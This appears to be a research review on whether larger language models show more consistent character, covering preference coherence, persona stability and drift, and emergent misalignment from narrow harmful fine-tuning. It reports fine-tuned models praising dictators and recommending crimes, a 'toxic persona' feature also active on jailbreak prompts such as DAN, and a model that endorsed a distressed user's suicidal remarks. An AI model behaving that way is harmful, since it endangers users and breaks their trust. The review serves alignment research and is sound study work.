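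In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the paper's experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. RobertM also objects that a model with almost no errors could score as highly incoherent, and that such a score would be little help in judging whether the model pursues goals effectively. One of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise term "cross-sample error-consistency".

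The paper's finding about reasoning is stronger than its finding about size. Errors in Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, as well as Qwen3, became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

This still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer on an attempt where it happens to be confused. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the experiments do not establish the conclusion. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning gives a model the chance to catch its mistakes on questions with a right answer. A personality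 questionnaire has no right answers, which may be why reasoning made models less steady in PERSIST.

*The Hot Mess of AI* measures errors on tasks and answers to safety questions, not traits. A model that told the same lie every time would score 0 for incoherence, while an honest model with an erratic memory would score close to 1. The safety questions come closest to measuring character, since they cover topics such as self-preservation and whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response to a question about being disconnected on nearly every attempt. But the comparisons by size used knowledge questions and an artificial task in mathematical optimisation, so they don't show whether larger models have more consistent values. The only inference the results support about character is that one well-behaved run is weaker evidence about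 the next on a long task than on a short one.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

If a model has values, its choices should be consistent with each other. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of triples of outcomes would form cycles. The rate fell steeply with capability, to below 1% in the largest models.

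More capable models also had stronger preferences, and a single scale of values predicted their choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues plotted most of these results against scores on a knowledge test, so the trends track capability more directly than parameter count. Some of the improvement may come from more capable models being less influenced by the order of the options. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent.

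Choosing between two short statements is very different from acting in a real situation. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire if it could save only one. The largest models named the option they valued most just over 60% of the time. This rate also rose with capability, which is some evidence that the preferences affect more than forced choices.

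Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, which made a ladder of seven steps. An invented example is a ladder that runs from a treatment that slightly eases an illness to one that cures it. The models compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model that prefers the weak treatment to a new library should also prefer the cure to the library. The researchers counted a ladder as coherent against a given outcome if the model never chose a higher step over that outcome less often than it chose a lower one.

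| Model | Coherent, reasoning off | Coherent, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, at 60%, did about as well as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply grow with size and that reasoning helps more, although it made GLM-4.5 worse. They suggest that distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may produce more coherent preferences than the larger model has. Distillation would also make the effect of size hard to isolate.

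These rankings are unreliable because the measure passes any model whose preference for the ladder never falls, including one whose choices never change from one step to the next. Constant choices can be reasonable if the unrelated outcome is far better than even the top step, but they aren't evidence of finely ordered values. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but responded very little to the steps. Its choices showed a significant trend in 58% of comparisons with reasoning on, against 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning off. Nano responded more to the steps, so it had more chances to put two of them in the wrong order.

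When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, the expected trend with size returned. Without reasoning, the three GPT-5.4 models, from smallest to largest, preferred the better version 95.8%, 98.4% and 99.0% of the time. Larger models are better at these simple comparisons, but it is much less clear that they apply the same values when they weigh an outcome against something unrelated.

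Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models were coherent in 89% of cases about life and species, but in only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training data. A larger model that learned those disagreements more faithfully would not necessarily have more coherent values.

### Little evidence across situations

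Repeat consistency mostly improves with size, at least up to some tens of billions of parameters. Researchers have seldom tested whether cross-situational consistency also improves, and one kind of consistency does not reliably predict the other. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' scores correlated at .965 or more from one run to another. But the models' rankings on direct questions about a tendency were unrelated to their rankings on questions that placed them in a scenario, with an average correlation of −.07.

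*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that a model that was more cautious than others in one of three tasks (navigation, medical triage and finance) was usually more cautious in the other two. This is good evidence of a trait that carries over between tasks, although all three involve decisions under uncertainty. The study does not show whether the trait becomes more consistent as models get larger.

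*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) comes closer to testing size and situation together. The study gave 22 models, from 4 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, moral dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. It then added a reason to break the rule, such as a more vivid description of the suffering or a victim who was a family member. Most of these reasons made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose that option.

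Models that followed the rules firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. The researchers list parameter count among the "driving factors for contextual sensitivity", which suggests that larger models, if anything, shift more. People in their survey shifted by similar amounts. It's often right to take circumstances into account, so a model that ignored them would be more consistent without having a better character.

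*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models gave nearly the same type of moral argument in six dilemmas, whether the problem was about harm, property or loyalty (intraclass correlation above .90). Larger models differed mainly in using richer language. A model could therefore score high on consistency across situations because it has a standard way of talking about ethics and pays little attention to the situation.

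Pressure from a user is a better test, because insistence alone is not a reason to change a moral judgement. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested this in models that handle images as well as text. Larger models were not reliably firmer, and in the Qwen family they were more likely than smaller ones to give up their moral position when the user rejected it. This could be because further training made them more responsive to users, which is also a kind of consistency.

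### Firmer character or more uniform training

Developers train larger and newer models to give approved answers, and this alone could make the answers vary less. *The Personality Illusion* found that fine-tuning made models' self-descriptions vary less, but these descriptions were a poor guide to behaviour. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training a model directly for consistency, by teaching it to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. A model trained this way could still be unpredictable on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

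The Llama results fit this explanation, since the later release beat the larger model in conversation. Costa and colleagues' results fit it too, since a model's developer accounts for its stability within a persona better than its size does. The growing similarity between models' preferences is harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models from different companies rank outcomes more alike, and they think overlapping pre-training data is the likely cause. If so, some of the similarity would exist before post-training begins.

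Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can help separate these explanations only if the method stays the same. In the ladder test, the base version of GLM-4.5 was coherent in 10% of cases and the post-trained version in 80%. This gap may overstate the effect of post-training, because the researchers scored the base model from its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a failure. The base model's choices followed a rising or falling curve as closely as those of most post-trained models.

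Size and training may also work together. When Ward and colleagues showed models a few examples of good answers in the test of helpful intentions, small models got worse and large ones improved. Some large base models then did about as well as their chat-trained versions. This fits the expectation that larger models learn the Assistant character more precisely from the same post-training. If that is right, any extra consistency would be a real effect of size, but it would depend on the evidence continuing to indicate the same character.

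## How well larger models take on other personas

A persona prompt deliberately changes the evidence about which character a text calls for, by telling the model that it is somebody else. If larger models are better at working out that character, they should play an assigned persona more steadily, and their answers should differ more between personas. Costa and colleagues measured the steadiness as within-persona stability (R) and the difference between personas as persona susceptibility (S).

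The 30 moral questions cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some of the 100 personas changed the models' answers a great deal. Averaged over the 15 models, one persona scored 4.40 out of 5 for purity and another scored 1.02.

| Series, from smaller to larger model | R | S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5: Haiku, Sonnet | 92, 108 | .75, .75 |
| Gemini 2.5: Flash Lite, Flash | 28, 10 | .81, 1.04 |
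| GPT-4.1: Nano, Mini, full | 12, 11, 14 | .72, .83, .82 |
| GPT-4o: Mini, full | 13, 10 | .66, .79 |
| Llama 4: Scout, Maverick | 4.6, 4.4 | .67, .71 |
| DeepSeek: V3, V3.1 | 3.3, 4.1 | .70, .79 |
| Grok 4: Fast, full | 3.3, 3.3 | .92, .77 |

R differs 33-fold between the steadiest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the least steady, DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3's answers varied about as much as if, for nearly every combination of persona and question, nine of its ten answers were the same and the tenth differed by one point. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers varied as if this happened for about 3 combinations in 100.

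Nearly all of this variation is between developers, with the six model families accounting for 96% of the variance in log R (η² = .963). Size makes no visible difference, since R rises at three of the eight steps from a smaller model to a larger one and falls at the other five.

The 33-fold gap is partly due to the low temperature of 0.1. Suppose two models each choose between neighbouring ratings, and the favourite's raw score is ahead by 0.2 in one model and 0.9 in the other. Their R values would be about 3 and 90 at a temperature of 0.1, but 2.0 and 2.2 at a temperature of 1. Costa and colleagues also found that the gaps between the OpenAI models narrowed as the temperature rose, although the order stayed the same. The ranking by R is therefore more informative than the ratio.

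S varies only 1.6-fold, from .66 to 1.04. It rises by .056 (± .035) with each step up in size, but a slope that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Without the two Gemini models, the slope would be about .036.

### What 15 models can show about training

Costa and colleagues attribute R mainly to post-training, because models from the same developer have similar R whatever their size, and developers post-train their models differently. They attribute S mainly to pre-training, because S hardly depends on the developer, and the models all learned from much the same text about how different kinds of people think about morality.

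The first half of this argument has a gap, because models from one developer usually share pre-training data and methods as well as post-training, so a difference between families could come from either. Five of the six families also contain only two models. The data make size an unlikely explanation for R, but they don't show which stage of training is responsible.

The evidence on S is weaker still. Family accounts for 54% of the variance in S, but sorting the 15 models into six groups at random would account for 36% on average. The difference isn't significant (p = .14), though with so few models, the test could easily miss a real family effect. S could also be similar across models because they all read the same 100 descriptions, from which any competent reader would draw similar conclusions. Measuring R and S in base models and in their post-trained versions would be a more direct test.

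Claude's high R has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic uses constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Costa and colleagues suggest that this gives Claude a more precise picture of how people with other values reason. They note that Claude's S is not the lowest of the models tested, so Claude isn't simply resistant to change. But post-training could also make Claude more confident in whatever rating it favours, which would raise R at a low temperature without any better understanding of the persona.

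Personas also affected some values less than others. In all 15 models, answers about fairness differed less between personas than answers did on average. This might mean part of a model's default character persists when it takes on a persona. However, the models averaged 4.4 out of 5 for fairness without a persona, so there was little room for higher scores, and few of the personas may have been people who care little about fairness.

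### Keeping a persona from one task to the next

Testing whether a persona lasts across tasks requires more than a questionnaire. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) tested five open models on surveys, essays, social media posts, single answers to open questions, and short conversations. The models took on personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics, such as a sad character, a pilot, or someone economically left-wing and socially libertarian. GPT-4o judged which traits each text showed.

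They measured consistency by entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

Here p(x) is the share of responses showing option x, such as "happy", and n is the number of options. H is 0 if every response shows the same option and 1 if the responses are evenly divided among the options. Nine happy responses and one sad one would give an H of 0.47.

Reusens and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent, but for the assigned trait, the two larger Llama models were about equally consistent, and both were more consistent than the smallest. The study ranked five models, with 5 being the most consistent, and the average ranks were 1.70 for Llama 3B, 3.50 for Llama 8B and 3.55 for Llama 70B. Only the 3B model differed significantly from others. For traits the persona didn't mention, the average rank kept rising with size, from 1.70 to 2.65 to 3.85. The three models also come from different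 Llama releases, so they differ in more than size.

Persona consistency also depended on the type of task and was highest in surveys, essays and social media posts. In open questions and conversations, an assigned trait was not significantly more consistent than traits the prompt hadn't mentioned. Some of this is weak evidence about the models, because a question about music gives a libertarian persona hardly any reason to mention politics, and Reusens and colleagues count a response with no clear political stance as inconsistent.

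When the prompt left a trait open, the models mostly wrote as happy, agreeable, conscientious and open characters, unless a stereotype suggested otherwise. For example, Qwen 2.5 32B's sad persona was also more introverted and less conscientious. The models had more trouble staying antagonistic or careless when asked to. An assigned persona thus seems to replace the parts of the Assistant persona that the prompt contradicts, though not always all of them.

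Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compare sizes more cleanly in *Beyond Static Personas*, using three models from the Qwen3 family. They instructed each model to show a high or low level of a Big Five trait while answering questions about varied situations. GPT-4o then scored how strongly the trait came through, with a maximum combined score of 10 for the two levels. They also tried strengthening the neurons linked to the trait.

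| Model | Simple prompt: score, variance | Elaborate prompt: score, variance | Strengthened neurons: score, variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 6.87, 1.50 | 7.90, 1.29 | 9.60, 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.63, 0.95 | 9.35, 0.71 | 9.89, 0.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.81, 0.83 | 9.27, 0.43 | 9.90, 0.06 |

As in the Llama comparison, most of the improvement came between the smallest model and the 8B model. With the elaborate prompt, the 14B model was slightly worse than the 8B model, though its scores varied less. Scores near 10 leave less room for variance, a problem that also affects the PERSIST results.

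The last column helps explain what improves with size. When its neurons were strengthened, even the 0.6B model expressed the traits more strongly than the 14B model did with either prompt. The small model could already produce the behaviour, so its main weakness was probably in turning a written description into the right behaviour.

Wei and colleagues also looked for signs of if-then profiles inside two 8B models. The neurons linked to a single trait were similar for related topics, but differed between other topics, at most about as much as they did between separate traits. This fits the idea that a model's extraversion about fashion is partly separate from its extraversion about philosophy. However, the comparison relies on a simplified map of a very large number of neurons, and the researchers had told the models to show these traits.

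### Training on answers that can be checked

Even post-training on mathematics can change how a model responds to personas. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested in *PerMix-RLVR* whether RLVR makes a model's accuracy depend less on its persona. Their stability score is the model's accuracy under its worst persona divided by its accuracy under its best.

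They argue that RLVR filters styles of answering. The reward ignores style, but a style that leads to more correct answers earns more reward, so the model uses it more. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer like a young child or like a teacher, and is right 25% of the time as the child and 50% as the teacher. In their idealised model, training multiplies the weight of each style by

1 + (k − 1)·μ

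where μ is the accuracy of the style and k shows how strongly training favours correct answers. If k is 9, the weights grow by factors of 3 and 5, and the childlike style falls from 50% of answers to 37.5%. The model has become worse at playing a child, although nobody trained it to stop.

If the training prompts include personas, the same theory gives the accuracy under each persona after training as

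k·μ / (k·μ + 1 − μ)

With the same numbers, accuracy rises from 25% to 75% as the child and from 50% to 90% as the teacher. The stability score rises from .50 to .83 because the weaker persona gains more.

Oh and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems in different ways. They measured the copies' accuracy on harder problems under 16 personas, and scored their role-play on a separate five-point test.

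| Further training | Accuracy, worst persona | Accuracy, best persona | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| RLVR with a random persona in each prompt | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Ordinary RLVR made accuracy somewhat steadier and role-play slightly worse. Imitating worked solutions hurt role-play much more. It also raised the stability score to about .8, but mostly by making the model worse under its best persona, so a higher stability score is not always an improvement.

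The effect of RLVR also depended on the task. On easy programming problems, it slightly lowered the stability score, from .74 to .72.

PerMix-RLVR, the method in the last row, gives the model a random persona with each problem but still rewards only the correct answer. It produced both the highest accuracy under the worst persona and the best role-play. The results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the gains may differ in size for other models. But they show that a model can perform more steadily without losing its ability to play characters. Ordinary RLVR may weaken role-play partly because the model never has to solve problems in character.

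### Leaving the Assistant persona without a request

A model can also move away from its default character without being asked. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this movement inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and, under each prompt, asked the model 240 questions whose answers should depend on who is speaking, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers in which the model didn't take on the role and averaged its internal state over the rest. This average represents each role as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

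Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The main direction had roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The roles' positions along it were very similar in all three models, with correlations above .92. The default Assistant lay almost at one end of this direction but well inside the range of roles on the next nine directions.

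The Assistant Axis is the model's average internal state as the default Assistant minus its average internal state across the other roles. The model's position on this axis shows how Assistant-like its current state is.

Part of this axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often produced text in the voice of helpful human characters, such as therapists and consultants. This supports Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects and refines a persona the model could already simulate.

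Lu and colleagues tested when three models leave the Assistant persona by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within the normal Assistant range when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three did this, regardless of which of three models played the user.

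The models stayed near the Assistant end when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. The models moved away from it when users revealed emotional distress, pressed them to reflect on their own nature, demanded descriptions of inner experience, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

This movement, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift, seems less gradual than the name suggests. In their analysis, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model that had taken on an unethical role also returned to the Assistant range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. This looks more like an if-then profile than a gradual loss of character: the model is Assistant-like when given a task and less so when someone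 confides in it. A long conversation still matters, because it affects what the user writes next.

Across many roles, a model's position on the axis correlated with how often it then answered harmful questions (r = .39 to .52), and replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. But roles about equally far from the Assistant can differ in character. For example, a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel. In one serious failure, Llama 3.3 70B began cautiously with a distressed user in a simulated conversation but later failed to recognise suicidal remarks and endorsed them.

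Position on the axis also has some causal influence on the model's behaviour. Whenever the model's internal state fell below a set minimum on the axis, Lu and colleagues raised it to that minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned bad characters, without reducing performance on four tests of ability. In a replay of the distressed user's conversation with this adjustment, Llama's reply recognised the danger and suggested seeking connection with other people.

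This study can't show whether larger models drift more. It covers only three models, each from a different family and all between 27 and 70 billion parameters. None was a reasoning model or among the strongest of its time.

### Which identities models prefer to keep

In other experiments, researchers asked 15 models which identity they would rather have. Each model got a system prompt that identified it with something, such as its parameters or its characteristic way of behaving. It then saw several alternative descriptions under neutral labels and rated switching to each from −2 to +2. Coherent descriptions based on parameters or character averaged almost +0.6, while one full of contradictions averaged −1.7.

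A second experiment compared six coherent identities in 13 models. Models chose to keep whichever identity they had been given 75–96% of the time, but those told only their name and that they were an AI assistant preferred to switch 84% of the time. Eleven of the 13 models gave their highest average rating to the identity based on character. Newer models generally distinguished more sharply between the identities, while older ones accepted a wider range. Model generations differ in training as well as size, so size alone may not explain this trend.

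Models' preference for their current identity is weaker evidence of a stable character than it appears. A follow-up study gave five models identities with built-in contradictions. In 36 of 48 combinations of identity and alternatives, the models that held the contradictory identity still rated it highest on average. This result was mostly due to GPT-4o and Grok 4.3. Grok often justified its rating by pointing out that the option matched its system prompt, which shows that it could find the matching text but not that it valued the identity. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, though it sometimes found reasons to accept them.

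All of these ratings are also self-reports. A model that rates its current identity highly might still abandon it after a few emotional messages, and the experiments didn't test this.

### Whether a model believes its role

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether language models can state a character's false beliefs without believing them, as an actor playing Aristotle can say that the Sun orbits the Earth. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they collected false statements the person would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible ether, and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

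Researchers measured belief with a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal state. They scaled its output so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also wrote each false belief into the model's side of the conversation, told it that many experts disagreed, and checked whether it defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

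A prompt was enough to make Llama identify as the character every time, but it had little effect on what the model represented as true. Training Llama on 300 questions and answers in character had almost as little effect. Open Character Training and fine-tuning on bad medical advice had more. Open Character Training teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of a character, then trains it on that character's reflections about itself. The fine-tuning on bad medical advice, shown in the last row of the table, caused emergent misalignment. That row uses different false statements, including denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

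| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers in character | .05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | .12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | .28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on questions and answers, the model often withdrew a false claim while continuing to speak as the character. When a claim was true and the character would have accepted it, the model defended it 65% of the time, so it wasn't giving way to every challenge. Role-play still had a small effect on the probe's scores, which were higher for falsehoods the character believed than for comparable ones the character would have rejected.

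Open Character Training had more effect on Llama, the larger model, than on Qwen. Llama defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, compared with 42% for Qwen, and the probe shifted by .12 for Llama and .09 for Qwen. After training, Llama was also 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts that the character couldn't have known. Larger models may take on a trained character more fully, but two models from different families are not enough to establish that.

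The probe may measure something other than belief, such as how plausible a statement sounds in context. Its scores only weakly predicted which claims a model would defend, with an average correlation of .21. The argument that role-play induced by prompting is shallow is convincing mainly because the probe's results agree with the model's behaviour when challenged.

### Do steadiness and switching trade off?

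For personas that a prompt assigns, there is no sign of a trade-off between playing each persona steadily (R) and changing answers between personas (S). The correlation between R and S was −.03 across Costa and colleagues' 15 models. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.5 to +.5, so a moderate trade-off remains possible. But Claude's results show that a model can play each persona very steadily and still change its answers between personas about as much as most other models do. PerMix-RLVR also improved steadiness and role-play together, so when ordinary RLVR improves one at the expense of the other, the training method is probably the cause.

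Very small models are poor at holding and expressing a persona, and models of about 8 billion parameters are much better at both. Beyond that size, the gains are small or uncertain, and R depends more on which developer made the model than on how large it is. This partly supports the comparison of a larger model with a good actor.

For safety, it matters more whether a model that plays other characters well also leaves the Assistant persona more easily when nobody asks it to. S can't be used to determine this, because it measures how well a model follows an explicit instruction. Lu and colleagues' work on persona drift is more relevant, but they did not measure S or compare model sizes within a family. A model could have a high S and drift very little if it had learned to change character only on request.

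## Why narrow harmful fine-tuning can change a whole character

Fine-tuning can move a model away from its Assistant persona even when no training example asks it to play another character. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 conversations in which the assistant answers a user's request for Python code with code that has a security flaw. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This was the first known case of emergent misalignment.

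*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original misalignment rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. As a control, Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can have the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set caused broad misalignment, while correct answers on the same subjects did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user who needed money quickly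 asked for ten ideas. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice began its list with "Rob a bank," while the original model began with freelancing.

### What sort of character would say this

Marks and colleagues explain this with the persona selection model, which predicts that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. A person who slips security flaws into someone else's code is probably not a competent, ethical assistant, and may be malicious. Training on such code therefore makes the Assistant more malicious in general, which shows in its answers on other subjects.

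The same reasoning applies to harmless fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. This reasoning also explains Betley's control. A good teacher would supply flawed code for a security course, so supplying it is no evidence of malice. A method called inoculation prompting relies on the same point.

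An invented example shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is good rather than malicious, and a malicious character is twice as likely as a good one to give each harmful answer in the training data. By Bayes' rule, each example halves the odds in favour of the good assistant. After n examples they are

1,000 / 2ⁿ

After ten examples the odds are about even, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. After another ten, the malicious character is about 1,000 times as likely as the good one. A model that tells characters apart better might treat each harmful answer as four times as likely from the malicious one, and then about five examples make the odds even. In general, the number needed is

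n = log(starting odds) / log(likelihood ratio)

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the answer is from the malicious character.

| Starting odds for the good assistant | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 to 1 | 72 examples | 10 examples | 5 examples |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 145 examples | 20 examples | 10 examples |

Raising the starting odds in favor of the good assistant a thousandfold only doubles the number of harmful examples needed to overcome them. A larger model could plausibly have both higher starting odds and a higher ratio. If the odds rise to a million to 1 and the ratio to 4, it again takes ten examples. The persona selection model therefore doesn't predict by itself whether larger models are harder or easier to corrupt.

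### Where training departs from this picture

The closest test of this arithmetic puts examples in a prompt instead of changing the model's parameters. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample answers from a character such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as that character would. The probability rose slowly, then suddenly, then levelled off, as Bayes' rule predicts when evidence builds up for something that started out very unlikely. The predictions of their fitted Bayesian model correlated at .98 with held-out results.

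However, the evidence from N examples grew more slowly than N. Bigelow and colleagues model it as growing with N^(1−α), where α is a fitted number. If α were 0.5 and the first example doubled the odds, it would take about 100 examples to bring odds of 1,000 to 1 against up to even, compared with ten if every example doubled them. Starting from a million to 1 against would take about 400, so the longer odds would quadruple the number of examples needed instead of doubling it.

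Fine-tuning also departs from Bayes' rule because a second pass over the same examples changes the parameters, even though it gives no new evidence about a character. If each harmful example were twice as likely to come from a bad character as from a good one, Bayes' rule would leave practically no chance that the Assistant was good after 6,000 examples. Yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the selected questions only 20% of the time. Part of this gap could be because even malicious characters behave normally much of the time.

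Reversing the misalignment took far fewer examples than this explanation predicts. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples removed nearly all of the misalignment. If each secure answer had counted for the good assistant as strongly as each insecure answer had counted against it, the reversal would have taken almost 6,000 examples. Either training gives recent examples far more weight, or the harmful examples had suppressed the Assistant persona without erasing it. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, although some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels.

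Mixing correct and harmful examples shows that the two kinds don't carry equal weight. If they did, the model would become misaligned once more than half the data was harmful. Wang and colleagues found some misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75%, so the balance depends on the subject. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that individual harmful examples also contribute unequally, and that the most damaging ones differ between models, so a single likelihood ratio for a whole set of examples is a simplification.

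Nadaf contrasts this kind of inference with a simpler account, in which changes that help the model with the narrow task also happen to make it broadly misaligned. He compared the two accounts in Qwen 2.5 14B, starting with the first training step. On identical code, a step with the insecure framing pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than a step with the educational framing in 69% of groups of test prompts. This fits the inference account, since only the implied intention differed.

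But the difference between the two framings was only about 7% as large as the push they shared, and a first training step on harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code. After 375 steps, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned free-form answers, if anything, more often (4.5–8.0%) than those trained on insecure code (1.8–5.2%). In this model, the implied intention measurably changed the direction of training but had no visible effect on behaviour.

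A later test by Nadaf favours the inference account more clearly. Nadaf kept the amount of bad data fixed but spread it over four subjects. Misalignment increased by more than the separate effects of the subjects and the variety of the data could explain. This fits the inference account, because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice on one. If the breadth of the misalignment were only a side effect, spreading out the data might have diluted the misalignment instead.

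### Persona directions inside the model

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model could already simulate, this should be detectable in the model's internal state. Wang and colleagues looked for it in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on text of the kind used in pre-training. They compared each feature's activity on test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and used the comparison to choose 1,000 features. They then strengthened or weakened these to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

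One feature controlled misalignment most strongly. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on persona prompts such as DAN. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the experiment from the well-behaved ones. This activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests.

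Other features on the list related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Models trained on absurdly wrong answers tended to activate features for sarcasm, while those trained on subtle errors activated one for understatement. This suggests that the training data affected which kind of bad character emerged.

Misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than a written answer, so the model probably drew on a bad character it could already represent. One such model wrote in its reasoning that it had a "bad boy persona".

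Researchers can also start from a trait and look for its direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors for this in 2025. They prompt a model to show a trait such as evil, prompt it to show the opposite, and subtract the average internal state in the second case from that in the first:

v = h₊ − h₋

Adding a trait's vector to the model's internal state strengthens that trait. According to Marks and colleagues, prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning all move a model along the same vectors, which supports the idea that fine-tuning works partly like a persona prompt.

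In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) measured when such directions appear. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B saved during pre-training. They found usable vectors after 0.22% of pre-training. The directions may have formed earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text.

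The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about .3 to the final ones, where 1 would mean identical directions. But when Moskvoretskii and colleagues added them to the post-trained model, they still changed the intended traits. Post-training had therefore not removed the model's ability to represent an evil character, although one stage of it made that character harder to bring out. Evil reached its full effect early in pre-training, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

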